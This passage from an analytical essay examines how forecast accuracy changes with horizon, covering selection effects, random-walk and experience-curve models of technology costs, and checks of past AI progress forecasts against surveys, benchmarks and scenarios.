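If slow trends made up 95 per cent of the five-year questions, the average score would improve to 0.126, and forecasts would seem to become more accurate the further ahead they looked.

The three forecasting projects fit this explanation. Organisers chose the questions for the Good Judgment Project, and accuracy there fell as the horizon grew. PredictionBook's users choose what to forecast, and its scores get slightly better at longer horizons. Metaculus is in between, since community members write most of the questions but everyone can see and answer them, and its accuracy falls less with horizon than the Good Judgment Project's. The projects differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove the explanation. Open Philanthropy calls it a working hypothesis and proposes testing it on Hypermind, a platform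 where outside clients commission the questions.

Selection also happens after forecasting, because only settled questions have scores. Of Open Philanthropy's 2,850 predictions, 1,345 were ready to score, but 45 per cent of those had no true or false verdict. Many were pending a decision on whether to renew the grant. If staff found it harder to settle the predictions that had gone badly, the scores would overstate the forecasters' accuracy.

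A less obvious problem is that niplav measured a forecast's range to the date when the question was settled, which can be long before its deadline. Suppose that in January 2020 someone gives a 5 per cent chance that two countries will sign a treaty by 2030. If they sign it in March 2020, the forecast counts as a two-month forecast with a very poor score of 0.90. If they never sign it, the same forecast counts as a ten-year forecast with an excellent score of 0.0025. Early surprises therefore worsen the scores of short-range forecasts, while the absence of surprises improves the scores of long-range ones.

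### Measuring decay on the same question

The cleanest way to measure how forecast accuracy decays with distance is to have people forecast the same question repeatedly as its date approaches, so that the subject stays the same. The comparisons within questions on Metaculus and PredictionBook come close to this, and they are the part of niplav's analysis that shows decay on both sites. In Tetlock's 25-year study, forecasters instead answered on a single day about three deadlines, so the longer horizons also gave events more time to happen.

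Even repeated forecasts can mislead if the question is whether something will happen by a certain date. If an event has a known, constant risk of 5 per cent a year and the deadline is ten years away, the right forecast is 40 per cent, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the event still hasn't happened a year before the deadline, the right forecast is 5 per cent, with an expected score of about 0.05. The score has improved even though the forecaster has learned nothing about what causes the event.

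A better test would use questions about the state of the world on a fixed date, such as how many countries will have nuclear weapons on 1 January 2050. The same people, or similar ones, would answer 25, 10, 5 and 1 years beforehand. Someone else would choose the questions, and every question would count in the results. No study has done all this over decades. The Japanese surveys of 1971 and 1976 come closest for technology, but their topics were not identical.

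## Trend extrapolations tested on historical data

If a technology has decades of cost records, researchers can run a hindcast, which comes close to the test that no group of experts has completed. They start from each past year in turn and use one fixed rule to forecast every later year in the record.

Trend extrapolations usually use one of two rules. The first is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now apply the term to any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. The second is Wright's law, or the experience curve. Theodore Wright, who studied aeroplane manufacture, proposed in 1936 that cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles.

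### Cost as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how fast the errors in forecasts from Moore's law should grow and tested the result against historical costs. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, so a drift of −0.1 means that cost falls by about 10 per cent a year.

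The older approach fitted a straight line to the logarithms of past prices and treated any departure from it as temporary. A random walk model treats shocks as lasting, so if a shortage makes a product 20 per cent more expensive this year, the forecasts for all later years start from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk model gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

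They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The remaining 53 included transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each one, they estimated the drift from six consecutive years of data (five yearly changes) and extended it for up to 20 years. They repeated this from every possible starting year, producing 6,391 forecasts.

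Raw errors can't be compared across technologies, because a typical shock is almost 20 times as large for memory chips as for milk. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the size of the technology's own recent shocks, and then by the amount that errors should grow with the forecast horizon. If their model was right, the results for all technologies and horizons should follow one bell-shaped distribution. They did, quite closely, once the model allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year.

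### Two sources of error

The formula for how errors grow is easiest to derive without that carry-over. Let *s*² be the variance of the yearly shocks, *m* the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and *t* the horizon in years.

1. The actual log cost after *t* years is today's log cost, plus *t* times the true drift, plus the sum of *t* future shocks.
2. The forecast is today's log cost plus *t* times the estimated drift.
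3. The error is the difference between them: *t* × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the future shocks.
4. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum of *t* future shocks has a variance of *s*²*t*.
5. The estimated drift is an average of *m* past changes, so its variance is *s*²/*m*. Multiplying the drift by *t* multiplies its variance by *t*², which gives *s*²*t*²/*m*.
6. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up. The mean squared error is *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

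The first term, *t*, comes from future events and would remain even if the true drift were known. The second term, *t*²/*m*, comes from not knowing the true drift, and it grows faster because an error in the slope matters more the further the line extends. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the history, and the second is larger beyond that.

With 20 past changes, the formula gives these values. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

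| Horizon | Future shocks (*t*) | Uncertain drift (*t*²/*m*) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5*s* |
| 10 years | 10 | 5 | 3.9*s* |
| 20 years | 20 | 20 | 6.3*s* |
| 40 years | 40 | 80 | 11.0*s* |

A longer history reduces only the second term. At a horizon of 20 years, the typical error is 10*s* with five past changes, 6.3*s* with 20, and 4.5*s* with an unlimited number. The formula assumes that the drift never changes. If it changed often, old data would be misleading, and a short history might work better. In the hindcasts, longer histories reduced the errors about as much as the formula implies, up to 16 yearly changes, the length Farmer and Lafond used in their main comparison.

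### From an error in cost to an error in years

Dividing an error in log cost by the yearly drift converts it into a timing error. If the drift and the typical shock are both 0.1, a five-year forecast based on 20 past changes typically misses the log cost by 0.25, or 2.5 years of progress. A 20-year forecast from the same data typically misses by 0.63, or 6.3 years.

These values are realistic. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster progress also had larger shocks, and their fitted line gives a typical shock of about 0.1 for a drift of that size. But individual technologies vary widely. The table applies the formula to four of them, again with 20 past changes.

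| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Typical shock | Timing error at 5 years | Timing error at 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.2 years | 3 years |
| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 2.1 years | 5 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3.8 years | 9 years |
| Magnesium | 0.04 | 0.09 | 5.6 years | 14 years |

Transistor costs have large shocks, but they fall so fast that a few years of progress make up for a bad year. This may partly explain why Albright's judges found computing forecasts more accurate than others.

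When progress is slow and shocks are large, a trend may be of little use for forecasting. Aluminium's log cost had a drift of about −0.02 a year and a typical yearly shock of 0.08. Extrapolating five yearly changes over 20 years would give a typical error of 0.8 in log cost, compared with about 0.54 from assuming that the cost would stay the same.

Under Mullins's proportional window, forecasts whose errors grow this way would even appear more accurate at longer range. In the example where drift and shock are both 0.1, if the timing errors follow a bell curve, the hit rate would rise from 45 per cent at five years to 66 per cent at 20. Under a fixed window of three years either way, it would fall from 77 per cent to 36 per cent.

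### Shocks that carry over

In the hindcasts, the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. One reason is that shocks often come in runs. A shortage that begins in one year may get worse in the next, and averaging prices over calendar years also spreads a single shock across two of them. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's new shock carry over into the following year. If *s*² is still the variance of the yearly changes around the drift, the mean squared error becomes

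*s*² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m*)(*t* + *t*²/*m*) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²).

A θ of 0.63 best matched the observed errors. In the example with drift and shock of 0.1, this raises the typical timing error from 2.5 to 3.3 years at a horizon of five years, and from 6.3 to 8.6 years at a horizon of 20. For long horizons and long histories, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, approximate the effect by multiplying the original mean squared error by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). For a θ of 0.63, this factor is 1.9, so the typical error grows by 38 per cent.

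The correction is less solid than the rest of the model, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to make the errors fit. Averaging estimates from each technology's own record gave about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low. The individual records are too short to show which value is right. The higher value may partly compensate for something the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time. It is safer to treat the correction as a margin learned from past errors than as a measurement of how long shocks last.

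Farmer and Lafond used the corrected formula to forecast the price of solar modules. In 2013 dollars, the capacity to generate one watt in full sunlight cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. They estimated the drift from 33 yearly changes. Their central forecast for 2030 works out at $0.82 × *e*^(−1.7), or about 15 cents. The typical error 17 years ahead is just over 1.0 in log cost, so the 95 per cent range runs from about 2 cents to $1.18. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correction for correlated shocks, the estimate would have been about 1 per cent.

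They also showed how to turn a cost forecast into a forecast of an event. If a rival technology cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and its price had no trend, solar would need ln 3 ÷ 0.10, or 11 years, to catch up, so there would be an even chance of solar being cheaper by 2024. If the rival's price stayed exactly constant, the typical timing error would be about eight years, most of the 11-year horizon.

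### Does it help to know production?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had earlier compared six curves on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They tested Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, a curve based on annual production, and two combinations. The combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison. A curve with more adjustable parameters can fit chance variations in a short record that don't recur in later data.

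Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Moore's law was almost as accurate, though the gap widened slightly at longer horizons. The square root of the error in log cost grew by about 0.025 a year, so the error grew at an increasing rate. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between curves. A forecaster would therefore gain more from knowing how erratic a technology's costs have been than from choosing the best curve.

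The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If total production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. For solar modules, Lafond's team found that total production grew by 0.318 a year in log units, or doubled about every 2.2 years. Log cost fell by 0.121 a year, or 0.264 per doubling, which is a 23 per cent fall in cost per doubling and matches their estimate from Wright's law.

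Lafond and colleagues hindcast the costs of 51 technologies using Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, and Moore's law, which predicts it from time. They gave Wright's law a large advantage by supplying each technology's actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Even so, Wright's law was only slightly better than Moore's, and when one was badly wrong, the other usually was as well. Cumulative production is a running sum, which smooths out good and bad years, so it added little information beyond the date.

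Moore's law therefore predicts costs at a future date nearly as well as Wright's law, and it doesn't require a forecast of production. The choice matters more when a government plans to speed up production, because this would make costs fall sooner under Wright's law but have no effect under Moore's law. The historical data can't show which law is right, because lower costs also lead people to buy more, and few of the records contain a sudden change in production.

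Wright's law also doesn't specify whose production to count. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares versions in which each country learns from its own solar installations with versions in which all countries learn together, and finds that global learning matters most. *The structure of technological learning* shows that, for equipment that makes hydrogen from water, several defensible versions of the law produce very different forecasts from the same learning rate. An error range calculated from one version doesn't include the uncertainty about which version to use.

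### Experts against curves

A curve's forecasting record is more informative alongside expert forecasts of the same costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests forecasts from structured expert surveys and four models, some based on time and some on production, against the actual 2019 costs of six technologies. These were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, as listed in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* The models forecast 2019 costs from various earlier years, using only the data up to each year.

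The models did better than the experts. Each forecast included a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true cost, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' central forecasts were also closer to the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, so they seem to have been overconfident as well as less accurate.

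Both methods underestimated progress, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by policy and markets, that sped up several technologies at once. If so, the six results are not independent. Even if they were, five or more of the six would fall on the pessimistic side by chance about one time in nine. Rupert Way, one of the team, says in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that no forecast extended more than 10 years ahead, so the comparison can't show which method loses accuracy faster over several decades.

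Forecasts for batteries were even more pessimistic. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that a collection of expert forecasts pointed to a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but battery packs reached that price in 2024. The paper recommends an experience curve because it fits the battery data almost perfectly. But a close fit to past prices does not show that a curve will forecast well, as Nagy's team found with the combined curve they had to discard.

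Some technologies have progressed more slowly than expected, so it would be a mistake to correct for this by assuming that progress always beats expectations. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports that forecasters in the previous decade overestimated cost reductions for nuclear power and underestimated them for offshore wind. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, progress at horizons beyond 11 years was slightly slower than the trend, the opposite of what the energy comparison found.

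Experts may be more useful for describing a technology than for forecasting its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much it needs customising for each site. Researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies of that type. In a check on three energy technologies, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 per cent of actual costs. The method could help with new technologies, which have no cost record to extrapolate.

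### Which technologies have a record

A technology enters these databases only if people kept making it and someone kept recording its cost. Nagy's team required at least 10 years of data with no gaps. Human hibernation, which Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000, never had a price to record. The hindcasts measure how well trends continue among technologies that survived, but don't measure how often promising technologies fail altogether.

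Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by dropping 13 technologies that lacked a clear downward trend, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil. They used each technology's full record to decide, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They report that removing further data made little difference, but this doesn't show how the results would change if the 13 technologies were put back.

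The 53 technologies are also less varied than they might seem, since 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware. Long records supply far more forecasts than short ones, and the record for American milk covers 79 years. The record lengths imply that only nine technologies supplied any 20-year forecasts, and that 54 of those 121 forecasts were about milk. Farmer and Lafond found broadly the same pattern when they gave each technology equal weight, but the evidence for the formula is still much thinner at 20 years than at five.

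### When the trend itself changes

The formula allows for uncertainty about the drift but assumes that the drift is constant, so it doesn't account for a lasting change in the rate of progress, known as a structural break. Suppose log cost has fallen by 0.1 a year and the rate halves just after someone makes a 20-year forecast. Without any other shocks, the cost will take 40 years to reach the forecast level. The forecast will be 20 years too early, compared with the typical timing error of 6.3 years given by the simple formula.

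Trends can reverse or speed up. The cost of building coal power plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that a statistical test suggests the cost of launching payloads into space has fallen more with each doubling of experience since about 2010 than it did before. Extrapolating from the earlier decades would have underestimated the decline. Nagy's team notes that information technology has improved at an accelerating rate over long periods, so assuming a constant drift would be reasonable only over shorter ones.

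Farmer and Lafond reply that their data contain several clear breaks, whose effects are already included in the errors they measured. Breaks were not common or large enough to make forecasting impossible. This answer is good for technologies like those in the sample, at horizons up to 20 years. It is much weaker for a technology whose progress depends on something that can run out or change suddenly, because even many stable records for technologies such as plastics don't show when that will happen.

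### What a cost forecast leaves out

Even an accurate forecast of cost may be little help in predicting what people will be able to do. The cost of solar electricity depends on the price of modules, but also on installation, interest rates, sunlight and, as solar's share grows, storage. Farmer and Lafond had no consistent records for several of these, so they forecast the price of modules and compared it with that of a hypothetical competing technology. How much solar power people would install is a separate question. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production strayed from an exponential trend more than cost did.

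Cost per unit also doesn't measure how the unit itself can change. A modern transistor does a different job from one sold singly in the 1960s, and television sets became much better as well as cheaper.

Forecasters can use a trend to predict when an event will happen only if they know what level the trend must reach. In the solar example, that level was the rival's price. For AI test scores, it would be the score that shows AI can do a particular job. An error in the assumed level adds to the error in the trend. If costs fall by about 10% a year and the true level is half the assumed one, the event comes about seven years late even when the cost forecast is perfect.

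## Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

AI forecasters have rarely had a cost curve to extend. Most have relied on judgment to give a date, a probability or a test score, looking anywhere from a few months to several decades ahead. Many of these forecasts have now come due, so short-range forecasts can be compared with long-range ones, although different people made them at different times.

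### Promises from the 1950s and 1960s

In 1955 a group of American researchers proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the proposal as one of five case studies and concludes that experts were generally overconfident.

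In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had both attended the workshop, forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion in 1997, 29 years late. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, so the theorem forecast was 28 years late if that result counts as important, and later if it doesn't. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which was wrong.

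People repeat these forecasts because they failed so badly, so they are weak evidence of how accurate typical forecasts are. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a larger collection of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Such a cluster is suspicious if it appears whatever year the predictions were made. Japanese experts, for example, kept predicting that a way to stop cancer spreading was about 15 to 20 years away. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 20 years was wrong, but the same prediction made in 2010 can't be checked until 2030.

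The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and reports that Armstrong and Sotala agree. Their public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. It therefore can't show that expertise is useless for predicting when AI will arrive, though it does show that experts disagreed considerably.

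Selection effects probably made the early forecasts look more optimistic than the field was. AI Impacts suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Surveys avoid the publication bias by asking everyone in a defined group.

### The milestones of 2016

Since 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators have surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, asking when AI will be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. These are forecasts of capability, so a task can count even if nobody uses the result.

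Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey six and a half years later. He used the median years by which researchers gave each task a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Because a lab might need another year to complete a feasible task, he compared what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023 with what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He judged that they had expected about nine tasks to be feasible, and that ten were.

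The total looks excellent, but his table allows a closer check. The check below groups the tasks by their 50 per cent dates and uses his rough estimates of the probabilities at five and a half years.

| 50 per cent date | Tasks | Number expected by the check | Number achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5.5 years | 8 | About 5 | 4 |
| Later | 24 | About 4 | 6 |

According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, dates by which tasks are given a 50 per cent chance of being achieved should prove too early about as often as too late. Four of the eight tasks whose dates had passed had been achieved, as expected, but two opposite errors had cancelled out. The dates tended to be too early for games and robots, where poker was the only one of five tasks achieved. The other three tasks, which were grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists and answering factual questions, had all been achieved.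 All six tasks achieved ahead of their dates involved language, code, sound or video, where the forecasts tended to be too late.

Some of the game tasks may not have been achieved because labs weren't interested in them. Labs moved towards language models after 2016, and Levermore could count only what they had done and published. A large lab might well have been able to build a champion Angry Birds AI by 2022 if it had wanted to.

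Levermore gives the researchers a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times as close. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. That shuffle was unlucky, since the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. A harder baseline, which keeps the researchers' total of nine but gives every task the same 28 per cent chance, scores 0.22. The researchers' own score improves to about 0.20 with Levermore's estimates for the years between their stated dates, so their knowledge of individual tasks improved their forecasts very little over this period. Most of the remaining tasks had a 50 per cent date in 2026, so a new check could now cover 28 of the 32.

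Later surveys give less reason for confidence. The second round, reported in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's article, objected that researchers in that round put several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT could do within months. At least one task had clearly been achieved before the survey began, so any researchers who put it years away misjudged what AI could already do. That mistake is easy to make when a survey assigns tasks at random, because a robotics specialist may be asked about essays.

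### How the dates moved

If researchers use all they know, they should revise their dates later about as often as earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2022 survey round with one from October 2023, which had 2,778 respondents. Of the 32 repeated tasks, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, with an average shift of one year. The date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 round, includes "sooner than we thought".

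Forecasts for some individual tasks moved much further. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey of people who had taken part in the 2016 one. They gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 survey's answer was 2059. (Levermore, who used only one of the two question formats, puts the 2016 answer at 2046.) The date moved 12 to 25 years earlier between the two surveys, so at least one of them was badly wrong, whenever the event happens.

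The wording of the question affects forecasts nearly as much as new information does. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents named a year for each probability, and the other half gave a probability for each year. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years in the first format and within 34 years in the second. When the survey asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116, although Grace and colleagues see little difference in meaning between all tasks and all occupations. Nobody can expect dates that change this much with the wording to be accurate to within a few years.

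### A long-unsolved problem

One task added to the survey by 2023 gives an AI a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and requires it to "solve one without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems. Researchers gave AI even odds of completing the task by 2050, 27 years away, which was the latest date for any task in the survey. It was also later than their date for machines that could do everything better than people, which should include mathematics.

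On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow.

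The Riemann proof does not quite match the survey's wording, because it involved more human input than the wording describes. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. OpenAI's release of about 700 mathematical results in October is a closer match. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A judge would still have to decide whether any of the solved problems was prominent enough for the list.

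A strict judge might therefore wait a little longer before marking the task as done, but this would hardly change the error, because the survey question is only whether a top lab could do it within a year. If the answer became yes in 2026, the forecast was 24 years too late on a 27-year horizon. If it became yes in 2030, the forecast would still be 20 years too late.

The mathematician Terence Tao had also speculated recently that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Williams. Forecasters with much shorter horizons were surprised too. Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and prediction markets gave low odds of the Riemann hypothesis being solved.

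### Why early checks find early arrivals

An error of 24 years is weaker evidence against a survey's long-range forecasts than it seems, because a check made three years after the survey can find hardly any other kind of error in them. If a task forecast for 2050 has happened by 2026, it is at least 24 years early. Nobody will know until after 2050 whether any of the other tasks with that date are late.

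Suppose researchers correctly give each of a hundred tasks an even chance of happening within 20 years, and the chance is the same every year. After five years, about 16 of the tasks will have happened, all at least 15 years before the 20-year mark. No task can be late yet, so an auditor who averaged the timing errors of those 16 would conclude that the researchers were far too cautious, even though their forecasts were correct. After 40 years, about 50 tasks would have happened early and 25 late, with 25 still to come.

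These errors also grow automatically with the forecast's horizon. In 2023, researchers put a robot wiring a new house 17 years away and a solution to the unsolved problem 27 years away. If both had happened in 2026, the errors would be 14 and 24 years, but the larger error would not mean that the longer forecast was less reasonable.

Probabilities are a safer guide because they show how surprising an early arrival should be. In 2016 the median researcher gave AI a 10 per cent chance of routinely devising and proving theorems good enough for top journals by 2026, and a 50 per cent chance by 2066. If a judge decided that AI had reached this level in 2026, it would be 40 years ahead of the 50 per cent date, but the median researcher would still have given it a 10 per cent chance of happening by then.

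### Benchmarks one to three years ahead

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for AI systems, scored the same way each time, so people can forecast a score and later check it against the actual one. In August 2021, the research group of Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest to forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

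| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57% | 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead the model) | 70% | 67% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in video) | 73% | 75% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. The other two results were also off-centre, but the forecasters had given them a reasonable probability. When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 7 per cent, and the forecasters expected it to pass 50 per cent four years later, in 2025. It did so in 2022. Steinhardt thought he and most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse.

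He then registered his own forecasts for the following June. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reports that his forecasts and the Metaculus community's, both made after the surprise of 2022, were well calibrated on MATH and MMLU. The original contest forecasters did worst, and MMLU scores were again much higher than they had expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked some of the same questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions, on subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results, which the institute discusses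 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

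In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. This is better evidence of excessive caution than the survey date for the unsolved problem, because the forecasters had said how unlikely they thought such an early result was.

The four results in the table suggest that both the experts and the superforecasters gave too little probability to fast progress. Even if the results always happened together, the chance of all four would be only that of the least likely one, 8.6 per cent by the experts' probabilities and 2.3 per cent by the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the chances would be about 1 in 500 and 1 in 32,000 respectively. The right figure for each group lies somewhere in between, though the results were far from independent,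 since better language models lifted all of them.

The superforecasters had earned that title mostly on questions about politics and economics, where change is usually slower than people expect and staying near the base rate works well. The same habit failed when they forecast AI progress after 2022. The experts were closer on all four results, but still too cautious.

### The survey for 2025

By 2025, forecasters had corrected much of their earlier error. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that the website AI Digest ran between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. At the time, people were debating whether larger models had stopped producing large gains. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so some respondents knew more than others.

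The respondents forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, the risk levels that OpenAI would assign to its models, AI companies' revenue, and how many Americans would name AI as an important problem. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies Cybench, a test of hacking skill, as the main miss among the benchmarks. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her answers were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

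The respondents chose to take part, and many probably followed AI closely, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what the average researcher expected. The forecasts do show that it is possible to predict benchmark results well a year ahead. A 2026 survey with similar questions can be checked at the end of December.

Enthusiasts made some much less accurate forecasts for the same year. One person in the collection *2025 in AI predictions* expected that by December an AI model would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2 per cent.

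The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides a longer series of one-year forecasts. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. The report has graded 69 of its predictions, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for the partial hits. Many of the predictions were about companies, laws and deals. The 48 per cent hit rate doesn't show that AI is hard to forecast a year ahead, because nobody has compared the predictions with a baseline, and authors who want interesting predictions will avoid the safe ones.

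### Scenarios, graded year by year

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a description of each year from 2022 to 2026. As Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) notes, it came out before ChatGPT. A reader graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). The last column of the table gives half credit for partly correct predictions. (The grader's printed totals contain a slip, but the yearly figures add up to the 35 predictions.)

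| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 56% |

Here one person forecast one subject at several horizons on the same day, which is rare. The score falls by 27 points from the 2022 predictions to the 2024 ones, which would mean a half-life of about three and a half years. But there were only nine predictions for 2022 and 16 for 2024, so the margin of error on that fall is about 35 points, and there may have been no real decline. The grader scored the predictions in roughly an hour, mostly by intuition.

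Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists three errors in Kokotajlo's forecasts. Two events happened earlier than he predicted. AI matched strong human players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2022 rather than 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come.

The essay's record is impressive, but people noticed it because it had come true, and nobody graded most of the many other forecasts about AI written in 2021. His next scenario is a fairer test, because it was famous before anyone could check it. "AI 2027", published in April 2025 with several co-authors, described AI abilities rising very fast up to the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65 per cent of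 the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, an event the scenario placed two years away would take about three years and one month.

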